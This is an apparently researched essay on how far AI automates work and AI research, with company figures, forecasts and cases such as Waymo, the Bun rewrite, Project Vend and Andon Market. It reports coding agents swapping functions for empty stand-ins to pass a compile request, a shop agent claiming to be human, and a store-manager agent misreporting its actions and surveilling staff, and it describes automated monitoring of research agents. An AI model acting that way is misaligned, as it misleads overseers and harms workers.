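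Upwork's management said on its first-quarter 2026 earnings call that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. The statement is more convincing than most company statements about AI because Upwork earns money from those contracts and had little reason to exaggerate the loss, though managers may have preferred to blame AI rather than their own product.

In February, Upwork (2026) had said that demand for its most sought-after skills was holding steady, even in coding and customer support. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Vollna's figures, because a list of top skills leaves out those clients have stopped asking for.

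Clients stopped offering small contracts when the best agent passed only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index. This suggests, even given the test's emphasis on design and video, that people can lose paid work to tools well before those tools can do whole projects alone. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer $80 for product descriptions can ask a chatbot for ten versions, pick one and correct the price it lists. The freelancer loses the work even though the owner has to supervise the whole job.

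New work replaces some of the work lost to AI. Huxiu reports an Upwork finding that jobs repairing or finishing AI-generated work grew by 70% in a year, and that in software they had reached 8.3 times their 2023 level. Total earnings from generative AI and creative contracts also rose by about 65%, because the number of contracts grew much faster than the pay for each one fell. OpenAI and Upwork's joint report of November 2026 found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, and clients with large budgets may just be more likely to mention AI.

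Siddiq and Zhang found that in the most exposed categories, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. A client who thinks anyone with a chatbot can produce acceptable work has reason to hire whoever is cheapest. Experienced freelancers can therefore lose income even if the number of jobs hardly changes.

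### Translators and radiologists

People often cite translators and radiologists as experts whose jobs survived capable AI. They are quite different cases.

Demand for freelance translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, according to research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Vollna counted a further 20% fall in translation postings on Upwork in 2025. Upwork covers only part of the profession, but many translators are self-employed, and payroll data on full-time employees leave them out. An agency could keep all its staff translators while halving the work it sends to freelancers, so stable employment figures for translators would be weak evidence that the profession was safe.

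In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later, so he was wrong about the job, though he may have been less wrong about how well software would read particular kinds of scan. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. If scans become cheaper to read, doctors may also order more of them.

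Headcount combines all of these effects in both radiology and translation. Measuring how much AI has taken over would require knowing what share of scans or pages nobody checks. That share could grow for years while the number of jobs stays the same.

### Companies that blame AI for layoffs

Executives are more willing than economists to say that AI has already replaced workers. In a British Standards Institution survey of more than 850 executives, 39% said that AI had led to cuts in entry-level roles, and 43% planned cuts within a year. In *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, Jacobs compares these answers with a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, which used federal data and found little disruption to US employment.

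The executives may be right, and national statistics may be too coarse to pick up the change. *Payrolls to Prompts* found substitution within individual firms, which spent less on freelancers as they spent more on AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

The other interpretation is that firms use AI as an excuse for job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, sounds better to investors if she says the company is becoming more efficient. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI a scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would rather the public didn't blame them for unemployment. His claim is also too strong, since clients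 were buying less freelance writing within months of ChatGPT's release.

A company might also cut staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do their work next year. The layoffs would then be a consequence of AI, but not evidence that it could do the work.

The payroll data favour the second reading for the economy as a whole. Departures have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI, which would be odd if AI were causing a large wave of dismissals. But the data can't settle the case of any particular firm. It would help to know whether the firm cut exposed jobs more than others, whether it later rehired people or brought in contractors, and whether customers still received the same service. A press release on the day of the layoffs doesn't provide this information.

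### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* gives the first result, 3.7% in September 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) cover the recent rise, from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The two recent figures come from the same question, so they are safer to compare with each other than with the 2023 figure.

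At half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this date only illustrates the pace. The survey also counts a two-person bakery the same as a national retailer. Surveys of workers give much higher figures, approaching 50% in research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. This is partly because big firms employ more people and partly because employees use chatbots that their managers never bought.

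Large companies are adopting AI faster. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. In Upwork's July announcement, the economist Nicholas Bloom, who sits on an Upwork advisory council, says most of the nearly 6,000 executives he and his colleagues surveyed reported little measurable impact from AI.

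Agents may be useful even if profits stay flat. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Firms may also be spending the savings on the AI itself, or still be reorganising, as factory owners were for decades after electricity arrived. However, McKinsey's figures make it harder to believe that agents were already running large parts of big companies in 2026, because replacing most of a department with an agent should have noticeably affected some company's earnings.

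The survey results also depend on what executives count as an agent. A firm could report that it is "scaling" agents whether it gives 10,000 employees an assistant that drafts emails for their approval or lets software approve invoices overnight, although the two systems have very different levels of autonomy.

### What the records can't distinguish

Employment figures would look almost the same under very different kinds of AI. Suppose one firm replaces ten clerks with a chatbot and one person who checks everything it writes, while a competitor replaces ten clerks with an agent that nobody checks. Payroll records would show nine jobs lost at the first firm and ten at the second, but not that only the second firm's AI works unsupervised.

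Independence would be even harder to find. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reported in March that clients' agents had begun posting jobs on Upwork for tasks they couldn't do themselves. Hayden Brown, the chief executive, said the agents weren't having much success, though she expected to see more of them. The agents showed some autonomy, but they were working for clients, who had assigned their work and would pay the freelancers.

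If an agent did this for itself, with money it had earned and was free to keep, it would appear in Upwork's statistics as one more buyer. Identifying it would require knowing who owned the account, who could close it and who decided the work was worth doing. None of the payroll records or surveys contains that information, so even much larger job losses than those recorded so far could come entirely from tools that people own and direct.

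## How much of AI research AI now does

Unlike payroll records, AI companies' logs show what their own agents do and how often people step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures during 2026. The figures concern AI doing the research that produces better AI, which could strengthen every other step in the argument that industry leads to independent AI.

### The arithmetic of the loop

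An AI company uses its current model to help with research. The research leads to a more capable model, which helps more with the next round. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But an explosion depends on how large each round's gain is compared with the one before.

In the table below, a new idea makes a model 10 points better on some scale of capability. The better model speeds up research, which produces a second gain, and so on.

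| Each gain compared with the last | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth | Total after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 120% | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 260 |

If each gain leads to another that is 60% as large, an initial gain of 10 points levels off at a total of about 25. At 120%, each gain is larger than the one before, and the tenth alone adds 52 points.

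A company in the first row could still progress quickly, because it also hires people and buys chips. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Progress can also speed up if rounds get shorter. If the first three rounds took 12, 6 and 3 months, the company in the first row would gain 0.8, then 1.0, then 1.2 points a month, even though each round's total gain was smaller than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that research in general can speed up while improvements get harder, as long as enough people work in parallel and share their results.

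People also mean different things by recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, according to METR (2026), while others reserve it for growth that keeps speeding up or for research that needs no people. *From Grind to Grasp* requires the gains to continue across a series of systems, each helping to build the next. A rising share of research done by AI doesn't show that this is happening, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and the companies have mostly measured that share.

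### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human staff, training chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, it could if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Past growth gives an estimate of about 1 for the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard, has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the chips used for experiments.

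The last term comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score. Judging by how scores rise with the computing used in training, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes this term 6.5 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

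The real figure is hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from an Anthropic survey in which staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. The loop's strength would then be a little under 0.6, close to the first row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it can't yet sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

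They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Anthropic has since said that AI has not doubled the speed of its research. A gain of less than twofold over the same 16 points would be under 5% a point. But averaging over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added well over 15%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

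A second way to estimate the middle term gives a better idea of what a self-sustaining loop would require. Older estimates of the trade-off between computing used to train a model and computing used to run it imply that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running about 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. The gain for research as a whole depends on how much of the work those copies do, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by their share of research spending. With the 30% figure, the loop would sustain itself once AI companies spent about half of their research budgets on running AI, while the 15% figure would require nearly all of their budgets. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say how large that part had been at the start.

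A shortage of computing power could weaken the loop as it speeds up. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If testing an idea properly takes thousands of chips, a company with a million AI researchers would have most of them waiting for chips. AI may also improve only some parts of the process, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI eliminates the cost of one, efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other.

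They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could accelerate through the narrow capabilities alone. Models would then get much better at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics, while improving slowly at judging what a client wants. That would change AI companies dramatically, but it would be weak evidence that AI was becoming general.

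However, the estimate leaves out the extra chips that revenue from better models would pay for. Those chips could help sustain the acceleration even if the research loop couldn't do so alone. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the best-known figure, which is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. The measure is fairly conservative, since the attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

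The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. Compilers have generated nearly all of the world's machine code for decades, but they aren't considered researchers. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

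The gain shrinks on the way from code to progress, as it did among programmers on GitHub.

| What Anthropic reported in 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Output with AI, by the median estimate of 130 research staff | about 4 |
| Speed of research, compared with no AI assistance | less than 2 |

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). This is roughly consistent with the earlier figures. If AI made people four times as fast at two-thirds of their work and didn't help with the rest, their work overall would go exactly twice as fast.

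The risk report's figure is the most useful of the three because it concerns research as a whole, but it is the company's judgement of itself. METR (2026) had reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

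In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so Claude worked under close direction on roughly two-thirds of all the work. None of it was at AL5, where Claude would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution by itself.

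Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. An outside organisation designed the scale, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the 26%. If an engineer gave detailed instructions in an unrecorded meeting, a rater could easily conclude that the engineer had given only general ones. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, provided that the raters and the records stayed much the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. The evaluators could check a sample of the ratings by talking to the people who did the work.

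Software now does most of the step-by-step supervision of the AI agents on Anthropic's main internal platform. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. People may also have read many of the finished results. The agents therefore have considerably more autonomy than the word "supervised" suggests, although the company still decides what they work on and can stop them.

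### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company made this assessment itself, against a goal it had set the previous autumn.

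By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The figure measures running time, so a researcher who leaves four agents working for six hours each adds three workdays, even if she discards all their work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

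OpenAI's data on interventions are more informative about autonomy. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks from researchers, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Since this counts only successes, the share of all such tasks that agents completed alone was even further below half.

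Agents wrote more code, monitored more training runs and answered so many technical questions that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company notes that they had many more chips.

People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge results and decide when to train or release a model. They used that authority in August, when the company restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability. The computing devoted to Astra-class models in OpenAI's reinforcement learning work fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the restriction did little to reduce their total use.

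OpenAI next aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It would come closer to independence than anything in the current figures, because choosing a question is a small part of choosing a goal. But OpenAI would still set the overall aim and pay for the chips, so it could stop the work, just as a drug company can close the laboratory of a scientist who chooses many of her own questions.

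### Tests on research problems

Anthropic asks each new model to take a program that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up this much.

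METR ran a similar test using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the process 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six models the record-holding version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing to improve it. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500, for each 1% of speedup, so they could be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000.

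The contrast supports a comparison in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which likens an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest. Programs that nobody has had time to improve have many easy improvements left, so agents can be very valuable to a company for a while. But the loop requires each model to make improvements that the last one couldn't, and the speedrun is the better test of this.

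Agents have also run a whole project. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 an hour. That was perhaps ten times as many hours as the people worked, though each hour was much cheaper. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

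In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them a score to aim for. Narayanan, who works with the team, described the set-up in his July keynote for AI as Normal Technology. Agents get a few thousand dollars to spend on a machine learning problem that researchers have already written a paper about but not yet made public. The agents can't find the answer online, and the people who judge their work have thought about the question for months. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering on two such problems, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the problems with GPT-5.6 Sol.

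This is the best independent evidence on whether AI can do research without people directing it, but it covers only two papers. Researchers who have spent months on one approach may judge another harshly, and the judges knew what they were looking for. Human researchers also have plenty of papers rejected. Both models are older than Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and on freelance projects the newer models did far better than Opus 4.8. Still, the agents completed the engineering, which is what the companies' figures mostly measure.

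### Work that a machine can check

Narayanan expected a result like this because he thinks AI improves much faster at work that a computer can score than at creative work.

He thinks people's work will shift from building systems to evaluating them. He compares this to the change from rowing boats, where the people who supply the power also steer, to ships with engines, where steering became a set of specialised jobs. He expects evaluation in AI research to become specialised in the same way, and he warns against automating peer review because researchers would then be handing over evaluation too.

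The test results fit his argument fairly well. Claude did best when it had a fixed score to improve and worst when experts judged the quality of the research. In November, METR's staff likewise found that none of the AI evaluations models had designed for them were useful.

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics in 2026. Astra helped tighten the bound on gaps between primes, and another OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture. Mathematicians would normally call such work creative. Narayanan could correctly reply that proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to verify, but that would weaken his contrast between verifiable tasks and creative ones. A machine that can easily check its attempts can try a huge number of them, and some of what it finds may be original. AI may therefore be limited more by the difficulty of checking ideas than by a lack of creativity.

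If so, AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and ordinary office work. A computer can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, but testing whether it still works at full scale may take weeks and thousands of chips. Finding out whether the resulting model has better judgment takes even longer. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most with making models more efficient to run, where results are easy to check, and less with new model designs.

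Anthropic's different answer to Narayanan is that the loop may not need much creativity. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at most of that. This describes recent progress reasonably well, but repeating the process would lead to better versions of the current kind of model. If LeCun or Marcus is right about the limits of that kind, finding the missing idea would matter more than all the fixes.

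The company also has early data on judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, then showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step was better than the person's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

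These were moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put this second result in a footnote, but it may be the more important one. A researcher who is stuck could gain a good deal from Claude's second opinion, but a laboratory that let Claude make every decision would lose many of its researchers' best ones. The use of an AI judge adds some uncertainty too, because automated judges elsewhere have scored newer models too highly.

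### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts of advanced AI depend on how strong this loop becomes. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, gave a 60% chance that a system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) gives December 2028 as the date for this milestone. Clark has unusually good information about Anthropic's research, but Anthropic benefits if people believe him.

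The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also treats the automation of AI research as the decisive event, and relies heavily on how fast time horizons are growing. In its April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. METR's November figure is slightly shorter, at about 3.6 months, which favours earlier dates if the ability to complete longer tasks leads to automated research. The results from the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested give reason to doubt that it does so directly.

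Other forecasters' estimates for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with good forecasting records) about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both the median view and the median expert's view would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about half of 80%, or 40%.

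Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, gives much earlier dates for much easier milestones. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires one system to pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an old Atari game. The second adds harder tests and a robot that can assemble a model car. Neither requires AI to outperform professionals across the economy.

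Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. Effective computing combines more chips with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

Forecasts of AI test performance have recently tended to be right or too cautious. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days that year, and by November METR estimated that it could do tasks that take about a working week. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. OpenAI also met its September deadline for an AI research intern, though it defined the term and judged the result itself.

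Predictions about work are harder to check. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the American think tank FAI, predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August seem to confirm the growth to tens of thousands, but only if an agent counts as a worker, and OpenAI's intervention data suggest that many agents need a person's help. Hinton's forecast about radiologists overlooked a similar gap between what software could do with a scan and what a hospital needed from a doctor.

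Clark's date of 2028 and the institute's date of 2050 can both be right. An AI system that designs its own successors would need to be excellent at coding, running experiments and choosing between research ideas. It could still be worse than a good lawyer at calming an angry client, or than a good manager at noticing that two colleagues have stopped speaking.

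## Cases of narrow automation, agent-run businesses and agents that exceeded their instructions

Outside AI laboratories, some machines do important work for hours or days with little supervision. A few have real customers and bank accounts, and others have broken into computers that nobody told them to access. These cases show more clearly than averages how much autonomy a system can gain without becoming independent.

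### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, where mistakes can kill people. Engineers made this possible by narrowing the job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opens its service one city at a time, maps the streets in advance and limits its cars to certain roads and weather conditions. The cars can't do anything except drive, which fits Narayanan's claim that automated, high-stakes systems currently have to give up being general-purpose.

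In February 2026, Waymo reported about 400,000 rides a week. Its best-known safety comparison covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Company researchers estimated how many crashes people would have had on similar roads, and found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The exact percentage is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the company was assessing its own product. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every person killed on the road. Still, few office agents have nearly this much evidence behind them, because a taxi repeats the same kind of task millions of times and its crashes are easy to recognize.

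Staff also support the cars remotely. When a car encounters something confusing, it can send staff a question or request a suggested path, though the car still does the driving. A small team can support a large fleet this way only while the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation from staff about what to do when a traffic light is out, and that the power cut had caused a sudden backlog of requests.

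A Waymo passenger chooses the destination, and the company owns the car and decides whether it runs. Longer trips or better driving wouldn't change that, so even a perfect safety record wouldn't be evidence of independence.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

A software project in May 2026 used a much more general system for a similarly well-defined job. Bun is a popular program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to release memory themselves. Small mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler will not build code that contains them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days.

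Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude saved the answers as a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The work used about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote or repaired some code, two more agents looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes without the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

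The agents wrote the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of it worked at first. The agents then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and moved on to Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The agents had far less autonomy than these figures suggest, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions. Early on, agents that shared a folder began undoing one another's work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which technically satisfied the request. He dealt with such problems by changing the workflow and running it again, a good example of the shift from doing the work to evaluating it that Narayanan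 expects.

The job also suited AI unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could compare the two. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Luke Burton's move to a new build tool also had a clear goal, but many of its requirements had never been written down.

The translation introduced 19 known faults that a million checks missed, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, but Rust's compiler removes the whole check, including the instruction, from the version that customers get. As a result, a feature worked for the developers but failed for users. The new version also fixed 128 faults in the old one.

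The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, for a total of $600,000 if each cost $200,000. But he would never have paid for that, because it would have meant a year without new features. He would more likely have kept the old code and gone on fixing its bugs. The agents therefore made a project worthwhile that nobody would otherwise have started, rather than replacing three engineers. This kind of extra demand can offset job losses when software gets cheaper.

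Sumner is not a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 that customers couldn't yet buy. Willison (2026) confirmed Sumner's claim that Anthropic was shipping the unreleased Rust version to customers by finding signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year is still a guess, though he knows the code very well.

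### Claudius and its vending machine

Running a shop is harder to check than translating a program, since no test can show that a price is right or that an employee deserves a day off. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tries out AI agents in real businesses, had a version of Claude named Claudius run a shop that began as a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves.

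The first phase, in 2025, lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also missed easy profits. Anthropic reports that when someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. By the end of the phase, few weeks were loss-making. Claudius ran on newer models, but Anthropic also gave it better tools, so it could see what it had paid for each item and compare suppliers in a browser. Anthropic also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most effective changes. The company compares the new procedures to bureaucracy,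 which helps an organisation remember past mistakes.

Another addition was an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius used the same model and shared many weaknesses. Bun's AI reviewers were more useful, but they had a narrow task and the support of a huge set of tests.

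Claudius's remaining mistakes were mostly about people and rules. It was ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote on the chief executive's name, then announced that an employee had been elected to run the business.

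*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as a business that an agent runs with no human input. But by Anthropic's own account, the agent, Claudius, had to ask a person before every purchase because it had no way to pay, and people often had to rescue it from awkward situations with customers. Those customers were unusually hostile. Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the machine, and Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded their own machine to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Customers in an ordinary office might have been kinder, but a business on the open internet would probably attract people with more to gain from fooling it.

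### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to run the business. They say they want to learn what such agents can and can't do before other firms rely on them, and have no plans for a chain of shops.

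Luna chose candles, books and games to sell, found painters online and gave them instructions by phone, interviewed job applicants and applied for a loan. But Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, and people there handle personnel matters, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg.

*KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after about five months. Sales had come to about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic roughly the same amount for the AI. Luna had estimated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even, but it averaged only about $130. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that the business was "down $62,000" after four months. That figure may be the remaining balance, mistaken for the loss, or it may include the AI bill, which would also bring the loss to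 about $60,000.

The shop depends on its sponsor whichever figure is right, because the rent alone is $270,000 over the full lease, nearly three times Luna's budget.

Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary retail errors. It asked $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25, and it ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Others came from being too agreeable. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. When a worker asked for an advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money from a payment account that it didn't have. It also posted somebody's salary where other staff could see it.

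The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists more serious problems, including false statements about what Luna had done, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. The record's summary is AI-generated, so it is more useful as a list of claims to check than as an independent finding. But etailment also reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

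Luna's first dismissal shows how little a headline can reveal about autonomy. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written. People reminded it of the policy, reviewed the decision and carried it out.

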